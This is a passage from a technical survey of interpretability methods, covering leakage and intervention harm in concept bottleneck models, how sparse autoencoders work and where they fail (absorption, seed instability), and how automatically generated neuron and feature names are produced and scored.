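He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a model with concept slots *Ĉ* and a side channel *Z*, they are:

- sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)
- localisation: *I*(*Y*; *Ĉ*ᵢ | *Z*, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ)

Here *C*₋ᵢ means every concept except *i*. Sufficiency requires the side channel to hold all the useful information that the concepts leave out. Localisation requires each slot to add as much information about the answer as the true concept would. If the side channel also held the evidence about the beak, the beak slot would add almost nothing, and localisation would fail.

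To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an endpoint loss, which is the task loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. He proves that, under idealised conditions, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. Localisation is harder to train for directly, but he hypothesises that it usually follows anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and using the beak slot for the beak is simpler than storing the same evidence again elsewhere. In an experiment that offers some support for this, he trained an ordinary bird classifier with the endpoint loss and no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its neurons with true concept values during training. The neurons came to match their assigned concepts fairly well without direct training to predict them.

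The main example is a bird model with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers. Trained with the endpoint loss, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. It recognised the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did, and correcting its concept predictions raised its accuracy further.

He also compared the five concepts that each of the two models weights most heavily for each species. On average, the models had 4.31 of the five in common. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.45, while a side-channel model without the endpoint loss shared only 2.01 with the independent bottleneck. He concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

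The weights indicate only that both predictors rank the concepts similarly, not how much of the answer comes from the concepts. Side-channel values have no fixed scale, so the network can combine small weights with large values. Also, 500 small contributions can together outweigh five large ones. The leaky model was 26 percentage points more accurate than the independent one, so many of its correct answers presumably depend on the side channel.

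### A correct correction and a wrong answer

A model might compute its answer as *ĉ* + *z*. For one input, the true concept and the correct answer are both 1. The encoder outputs *ĉ* = 0, but the side channel has learned to output *z* = 1, so the model correctly answers 1. If a person then sees that the concept is present and changes *ĉ* to 1, the answer becomes 2 because the side channel is still compensating for the encoder's mistake.

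Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call this intervention harm. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts *S* as

η(*S*) = (average task loss after correcting *S*) − (average task loss before any correction)

where the side channel stays fixed. A positive value means that true information made the model's answers worse on average.

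They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof uses a model with two independent coin flips, a named concept *C* and a missing concept *U*. In one example, the correct answer is *Y* = *C* + 10*U*, and the encoder's estimate of *C*, written *Ĉ*, is wrong 1% of the time. The side channel *Z* is 1 if *Ĉ* and *U* differ, and 0 if they are equal. The predictor can therefore recover *U* by checking whether *Ĉ* and *Z* differ, and it adds 10 to *Ĉ* if they do.

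Suppose *C* = 1 and *U* = 0, so the correct answer is 1, but the encoder outputs *Ĉ* = 0. Then *Z* = 0 and the model answers 0, which is wrong by 1. Correcting *Ĉ* to 1 makes it differ from *Z*, so the predictor treats *U* as 1 and answers 11, which is wrong by 10. Over all inputs, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet the side channel holds 0.92 of the one bit that sufficiency requires. Rarer encoder errors would bring it closer to one bit, and replacing 10 with a larger number would increase the harm.

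The theorem shows that the two conditions are not enough to make corrections safe. This weakens Espinosa Zarlenga's original position less than it might seem, since he had already written that no property of the concept slots alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the predictor. The model in the proof is also rather contrived, and the endpoint loss would penalise it heavily. A more practical question is whether models trained with the endpoint loss still respond badly to corrections.

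### Correcting only some of the concepts

The endpoint loss covers the case where someone has corrected every concept, but few people would check 50 attributes of a bird. Correcting only some concepts can make a right answer wrong, even when correcting all of them would not. Suppose a model outputs *ĉ*₁ − *ĉ*₂, and both true concepts are 1 but both predictions are 0. The output is correctly 0 before any correction and after both, but after only the first it is 1, which is wrong. This can happen without a side channel because the two mistakes cancelled out until one was corrected.

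Verghese and colleagues therefore propose a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

*L*(mono) = average of max(0, loss after correcting *S* and *i* − loss after correcting *S*)

The training method picks a random set *S* of concepts that are already correct and one further concept *i*. In the example, with squared error, the first correction raises the loss from 0 to 1 and adds a penalty of 1, while the second lowers the loss and adds no penalty. The penalty adjusts the side channel and the predictor but not the concept predictions, so the model cannot reduce it by directly distorting its concepts.

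They first tested the loss on artificial data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 missing ones. They tried all 120 orders in which a person could correct the five. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. Harmful orders were more common when the missing concepts mattered more to the answer. Adding the monotonic loss to the endpoint loss reduced the largest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%. At moderate settings, the extra losses changed accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points.

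For bird photographs, they chose 80 different sets of 50 attributes, trained three models on each set and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Without the extra losses, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, correcting them all lowered it by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. The largest harm along the way averaged 0.0054. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and the average largest harm to 0.0004. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78% for all three kinds of model.

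These harms are common but small on average. Because the loss is logarithmic, an increase of 0.0054 lowers the probability given to the correct species by about half a percent of its value, as a geometric average. A few test images could still be seriously harmed without raising the average loss much. The researchers counted an order as harmful if the loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point, which helps explain the high percentages. Larger effects occur in other models. Galliamov and colleagues found pronounced dips in accuracy partway through a series of corrections to jointly trained bottlenecks, while accuracy rose steadily in models with their penalty.

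The extra losses make concept predictions slightly less accurate. On birds, the endpoint loss raised the concept prediction error from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the monotonic loss brought it back only to 0.146. The tests also assume that people correct concepts in random order and never make mistakes. Someone who starts with the most obvious errors could see better or worse results.

### Which objections to leakage hold up

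The objection about corrections is true of some leaky models but not all. When Espinosa Zarlenga gave his models all 112 bird attributes, corrections improved even those that had stopped responding to them with 22 attributes, although one kind improved very little. Low leakage doesn't guarantee good results either, as the cancelling mistakes above show. The only reliable approach is to test corrections on the model in question, including corrections of a few concepts at a time.

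The objection about interpretation is stronger. Espinosa Zarlenga considers it too vague to test, and argues that a leak-free model with an incomplete concept list can't fully explain its predictions either. But a strict bottleneck with yes-or-no slots can fully explain its predictions, because they depend only on the displayed values, even if its concepts can't fully explain the correct answer. The objection can also be tested, for example by checking how well the displayed values alone identify the species, as Saralajew and colleagues did. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that a partial explanation can still be useful, provided people know it is partial.

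The safety objection has received the least attention in this dispute. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections much less effective when new inputs differ from the training data, and that predictors may exploit accidental associations. He sets the second concern aside because it applies to all neural networks, but people often choose a bottleneck because they want to find such associations. If the encoder outputs 0.95 instead of 0.90 for black wings because there is water in the background, the concept list will still show black wings, and readers won't learn that the species prediction depends on the water.

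## Learning concepts from activations without labels

A list of concepts written by a person can leave out concepts that the network uses, as the black and white labels for Othello pieces did. An algorithm can instead find the concepts in the network's activations.

### Clusters, factors and completeness

Early methods worked on images. ACE (2019) cuts the pictures of a class into patches, records the network's activation for each patch and groups similar activations into clusters. If one cluster contains patches of stripes, the user can compute a TCAV score for it. But each patch belongs to only one cluster, so a patch of striped fur can't count as both stripes and fur. CRAFT (2023) avoids this with matrix factorisation. It stores the activation of each patch as a row of a matrix *A*, then looks for two smaller matrices *U* and *V*, without negative entries, such that *A* ≈ *UV*. The rows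 of *V* are concept directions, and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each patch.

Yeh and colleagues (2020) proposed a completeness score for how much of a network's behaviour a set of concepts can account for. They rebuild the activation from the concept values alone, pass it through the remaining layers and measure the accuracy:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

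If the network is 90% accurate, guessing is 10% accurate and predictions from the concepts are 74% accurate, the score is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. A high score does not show that the concepts mean anything to a person. Similarly, Tapli and colleagues' bottlenecks had high accuracy even though they were made of random strings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, which stays unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature values *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from them:

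*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*v*ₘ + *c*

Each *v*ᵢ is the direction of one feature and has length one, and *b* and *c* are constants learned in training. The set of features is called a dictionary. It usually has many more entries than *h* has numbers, often 32 times as many. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

averaged over many activations. The squared error is the reconstruction loss, and the rest is the sparsity loss, which favours using few features at a time. Afterwards, someone names each feature, usually by asking a language model what the texts that activate it have in common.

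Suppose *h* has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "French" with direction (1, 0), "legal" with direction (0.6, 0.8) and "computer code" with direction (−1, 0). For a word in a French contract, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). With no constants, the encoder could compute:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Result | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, −0.75) | 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 | 2 |
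| Legal | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1 |
| Computer code | (−1, 0) | −2.6 | 0 |

The decoder then returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), so the reconstruction is perfect. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity loss is 0.3. Lowering "French" from 2 to 1.95 would add 0.0025 to the squared error but subtract 0.005 from the sparsity loss, so the penalty makes feature values slightly too small.

The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest feature values for each activation. With *k* = 2 the example is unchanged. With *k* = 1 only "French" remains, and the reconstruction (2, 0) has a squared error of 1. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a TopK feature can be switched off just because other features have higher values. BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of activations as a whole, and JumpReLU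 learns a separate threshold for each feature.

In practice the reconstruction always leaves an error, *e* = *h* − *ĥ*, so replacing *h* with an edited reconstruction removes *e* as well as changing the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends adding only the change in the feature, (new value − old value) × *v*ᵢ, to the original activation.

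An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, and how many it finds can depend heavily on the type of SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

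### What a larger dictionary adds

A larger dictionary often divides a broad feature into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into features for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this split a problem in itself, because both features are easy to recognise and some users will want the distinction.

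Larger dictionaries also contain features that smaller ones lack. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the same layer of GPT-2. The larger one had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding these features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, while adding features that did have a close counterpart tended to make them worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

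Absorption is a more troublesome effect of sparsity. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for "S" when asked for the word's first letter. Deleting only the part of the feature that did not lie along the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

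Absorption lowers the sparsity loss. Let *p* and *q* be perpendicular unit vectors, where *p* is the direction for "starts with S" and *q* is the direction for everything else about "short". The activation for "short" is *p* + *q*. Two separate features would each need a value of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along *p* + *q* gives the same reconstruction with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature must then be zero on "short", or *p* would be counted twice.

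Chanin and colleagues got the same result with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. More training data may not help. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing the training budget tenfold slightly improved how well the SAE preserved the model's predictions but raised measured absorption from about 11% to 19%.

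A feature labelled "starts with S" may actually mean "starts with S, except for some words that have their own feature". The examples that activate it most strongly won't reveal the exceptions. This is a serious problem for someone trying to use a feature to detect every case of, say, deception.

### Same data, different features

SAE training starts from random numbers, which should hardly matter if SAEs find the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines these numbers.

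The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first had to match features between dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

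Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared across random seeds, compared with 42% in a 32,000-feature dictionary for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of Pythia's features appeared in only one dictionary. Some of these had accurate descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature that is easy to name may still not appear in another run.

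Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and dictionary sizes differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

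Here, a feature counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares three types of SAE with similar numbers of active features.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

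The more stable types reconstruct the activations less well, although the difference is very small for JumpReLU. With longer training, the share of unstable TopK features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Stable features matter more than unstable ones, both for the reconstruction and for GPT-2's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of each, making the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features still did much more damage. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as word fragments. The descriptions of 39% of them mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

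### One plane, several sets of axes

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs span nearly the same subspace even though their individual directions differ, so these features are not just noise.

The three colour directions from the superposition example can illustrate this. Suppose they are arrows from the centre of a clock face, with "red" pointing to 12 o'clock, "green" to 4 and "blue" to 8. You can reach any point on the face by moving some distance along one or two of these arrows. You can do the same with arrows pointing to 2, 6 and 10 o'clock, labelled "yellow", "cyan" and "magenta". If all the arrows are the same length, yellow equals red plus green, and red equals yellow plus magenta.

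If an SAE has room for only three features in this plane, pure red takes one feature in the first dictionary and two in the second, while pure yellow takes two in the first and one in the second. When red and yellow inputs are equally common, and likewise for the other colours, the two dictionaries are equally sparse on average, so the random seed may determine which one training finds. Each arrow is 60 degrees from its two nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is too low to count as a match. Someone comparing the features one by one would therefore conclude that the dictionaries have nothing in common, although they describe the same plane.

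Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features that pointed in independent directions and 20 that shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 did so only about 25% of the time. This shows that sharing a plane can make features unstable, but it doesn't establish that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has a similar cause. In GPT-2, the unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole layer, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Subspaces that large would overlap considerably anyway, so the match between runs is less striking than it would be for a plane.

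### Is there one correct set of features?

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken down further). The "make sure" feature shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. A larger dictionary could include the missing features, but Leask and colleagues argue that its features are often not atomic.

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. If the dictionary instead has nine features, one for each combination, it uses only one. The sparsity loss therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though its features are less basic.

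To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It described each of the 49,152 directions with about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. Breaking a direction into parts also doesn't show that the network treats those parts separately.

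Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* features from some true dictionary, that the dictionary's directions don't overlap too much, and that every combination of *K* features occurs, with sufficiently varied relative strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer than *K* features each, and that any dictionary with fewer entries than the true one needs at least 2*K* features for some activations.

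This theorem doesn't apply to the blue square because its features don't combine freely. No object is both red and blue, and a single direction can replace "blue" and "square" if they always have the same strength, but not if their relative strengths vary. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how freely features combine in real networks.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, larger dictionaries should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, the overlap was usually zero and never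 above 15%.

Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones, as the theory predicts for hierarchies such as species. Their return does not rule out absorption, because a feature can count as recovered and still miss some cases. Together with the work on seeds, these results suggest that SAEs find a common core of features plus others that depend on the settings. The results don't yet show that this core is the complete set of features the network uses.

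### Against simple probes

If SAE features match the concepts a network uses, they should make it easier to detect those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on up to 128 selected SAE features and compared these probes with ordinary methods applied to the full activation. They expected the features to help most when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, or when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. On average, the features did not help in any of these settings.

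With plenty of data, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the tasks. An earlier study with results more favourable to SAE probes had combined information from all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this for the SAE probes alone, those probes won on 19.6% of tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a good way to combine tokens.

A feature can be narrower than its label. For example, a feature labeled "living room" ranked English texts containing the phrase above those without it 99% of the time, but did so only 64% of the time for French texts. It was not active on the French phrase at all.

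In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompts. Partly for this reason, they made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect decomposition might not make probes generalise better, so the test is weak evidence of whether the features are right. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a clear gap still suggests the SAE failed to find the relevant concept. Marks is right that a probe on the full activation has an advantage, since it can also use whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. But the French example shows that at least some of the gap comes from the features themselves.

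Results on steering are mixed. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines outperform SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can do better. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was steered to answer in a chosen language. A plain difference of means scored 84.5, and its SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

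Korznikov and colleagues used SAEs with some parts kept random as another baseline. Keeping each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction hardly lowered scores on common tests. For example, on a test of changing one fact about a subject without changing others, normally trained SAEs scored about 0.72 and the restricted ones about 0.73. The restriction still allows large changes, because a unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Fixing the decoder directions completely lowered scores on the fact-changing test to between 0.57 and 0.62 and, in one comparison, lowered the variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58. Training clearly improves the directions, but a fairly high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right ones.

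### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. A country can be divided by postcode or by river basin, and each division is useful for some questions, though neither is the true one. Both sets of arrows on the clock face likewise describe every point correctly. Zhang and colleagues add that a feature that responds to both tigers and cars has several meanings only relative to human vocabulary, since the inputs that activate it still form a definite set.

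The strongest case for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results concern known concepts, for which a probe can be trained directly, and that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown ones. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues examined texts written by people and by ChatGPT. An SAE feature that helped distinguish them responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe could have revealed this too, but SAE features come with descriptions that are easy to search.

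Learning without labels can also help when the labels are wrong. In a collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, a vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote better than a probe trained on the original labels did.

For such purposes, getting different features from another seed does little harm, because the user can check each discovery against the data. It also does little harm to bottleneck models built from SAE features, such as AnyBottle and the earlier *Discover-then-Name* (2024), because they need features that people can name but not a unique set.

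A claim that a network lacks a concept needs much more evidence than a failed search of one dictionary. A search for deception, for example, may find nothing because the concept is too rare for that dictionary, has been absorbed into narrower features, or was divided differently in that run. Training more SAEs with other seeds can reveal some of these gaps. Gerasimov and colleagues combined features that recurred across runs into a new dictionary, which explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one after brief further training. This makes the features more reproducible, but the combined dictionary would still lack any concept that every run missed.

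## Giving an internal unit a name, and testing whether the name fits

Neither the features a sparse autoencoder finds nor the neurons of an ordinary network come with names. Researchers developed the first automatic naming methods for neurons.

### Matching a neuron to a labelled region

In a convolutional network, a neuron computes the same weighted sum at every position in an image, so it produces a map of where its pattern occurs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared these maps with regions that people had outlined and labelled. Their image collection, Broden, covers more than 1,000 concepts, including colours, materials, scenes, objects and object parts.

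For each neuron, they find the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarge the map to the size of the image and keep the area *M* where the activation is above this value. They then compare *M* with the labelled region *L* of each concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

Suppose the map covers 40 pixels, the labelled region covers 50, and 20 pixels lie in both. Together they cover 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 pixels, so the IoU is 20/70, or 0.29. In practice, the method adds up the intersections and the unions over many images before dividing. It then names the neuron after the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

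This cut-off is very low. In the example, an overlap of 4 pixels would be enough (4/86 = 0.047). Even so, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of neurons in the most interpretable network tested pass it, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any neuron. Some of these failures may come from the method. *M* covers only about 0.5% of all positions, so if a quarter of all pixels are grey, a neuron that responds only to grey can reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.25 = 0.02. The method also cannot find a concept that Broden lacks.

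Bau and colleagues asked people whether each name described the image areas that most activated its neuron. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human-written names in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names, partly because Broden has few words for simple visual patterns, and 82% of the human-written names.

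They also replaced the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those neurons that preserved all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so in this network single neurons match human concepts much more often than random mixtures do.

### Using an image-text model to choose the word

Outlining regions by hand is slow, and it limits the names to a fixed list. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoid both problems by using CLIP. They calculate the similarity of every picture in a collection to every word in a list, record the neuron's average activation on each picture, and choose the word whose similarities best follow the activations. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

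| Picture | Neuron's activation | Similarity to "stripes" | Similarity to "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Striped shirt | 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Horse | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plain shirt | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The cosine similarity between the activation column and the word's column is 0.94 for "stripes" and 0.88 for "zebra", so the neuron gets the name "stripes". Without the striped shirt, the values are 0.90 and 0.97, and the name becomes "zebra". The choice of pictures can therefore change the name given to the same neuron. Oikarinen and Weng found that cosine similarity works poorly in practice, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the neuron. They prefer a measure that focuses on the pictures that activate it strongly.

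CLIP-Dissect tests its names on the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. On 267 scene classes, it found the exact name for 58% of the neurons, compared with 44% for Network Dissection with the same pictures and word list. Neurons in earlier layers have no official names to compare with. When people judged 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5% on average.

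Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, start from the 30 or so pictures that activate a neuron most. They crop each picture to the part that matters for the neuron, turn the crops into CLIP vectors and average them. The neuron gets the name whose text vector is closest to the average, or no name if none is close enough. Users can also type a word to search for matching neurons. Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* page suggests typing "watermark" to find neurons that might reveal a problem with the training data.

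Averaging works well if the crops all show the same thing. For a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, the average may lie between the two and match neither. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also measure how clear a neuron's examples are and whether they fall into several groups.

A name can also mislead if the neuron responds to things other than the named concept. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan et al., 2026) gives the example of a neuron named "sky". It may be active on nearly every picture of the sky (high recall) but also on many pictures of rivers or skyscrapers without any sky (low precision). Suppose it is active on 90% of pictures with sky and 30% of those without, and 10% of all pictures show sky. Then only 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27) = 25% of the pictures that activate it contain sky. The paper suggests attaching an error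 margin to each name, so that users know how likely the name is to be right when the neuron is active.

### Why the top examples mislead

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical procedure, in which a language model names a feature after reading texts from across the feature's whole range of activations. A model that sees only the strongest examples can miss weaker responses with a different meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature's responses to other bridges.

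The strongest examples also depend on which texts the researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that most activated it began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each collection alone would have suggested a clear but different name for the neuron.

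Two annotators looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons, using four collections of text. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for sentences chosen at random, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections. Random directions in the activation space showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases.

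Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to the geometry of the activations. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often come from the same small cluster and have something in common, even if the direction itself has no general meaning. Some directions have a meaning within one collection but not outside it. Annotators can also find patterns that aren't there.

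The result for random directions seems to contradict Network Dissection, where mixing the neurons removed most of the matches, but the two studies used different networks and different tests. Network Dissection compares a neuron with a fixed list of concepts across a whole collection of images, whereas the annotators could accept any pattern shared by at least three of ten sentences. A pattern in the top examples is much easier to find than a match across a whole collection, so it is weaker evidence for a name. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

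### Scoring a name on new inputs

A good name should allow someone to predict when the unit will be active on inputs that the namer has not seen. Researchers usually give this task to a language model. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four scores:

| Score | Task for the scoring model |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's activation on each token from the name alone |
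| Detection | Decide which of several texts activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a text fit the name |
| Purity | Judge which texts contain the named concept, to check whether these have the highest activations |

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of fuzzing. If the name is "words related to American football positions", the scoring model should accept a text with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked.

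For SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, van der Ben and colleagues report average detection scores between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the collection of texts. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1, so a typical name is informative but far from complete.

The scores for individual features are much less reliable than the averages. For simulation on Pythia, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Lists of the ten best-named features from two random draws of texts overlapped about as little as chance would predict, which is 0.4 shared features on average for roughly 250 features. Rewording a name usually changed its score only slightly, except when the score came from fuzzing.

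Some variation is reasonable, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But the rankings also disagreed between two similar collections of general web text, so a single run is a poor basis for choosing which features to study or for claiming that one type of SAE is easier to interpret than another. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also notes that automatic naming scores rarely differ significantly between types of SAE.

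The choice of negative examples also matters. If a feature responds to Supreme Court citations, the name "legal text" is enough to distinguish the citations from random web pages, but not from contracts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by including texts that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the feature under study. It also has two language models each score the names the other proposed, so neither scores its own.

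### Scoring a name by what it can cause

In another test, a language model writes new texts that fit the name, and the researcher checks whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this test together with two others. One measures how well a name captures the inputs that activate a feature, and the other measures how well it captures the feature's effect on the model's output.

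They compared names from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, with names from an explainer they trained themselves. The table shows averages over six layers, two each in Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Source of the name | New texts activate the feature | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o-mini) | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
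| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| Trained explainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

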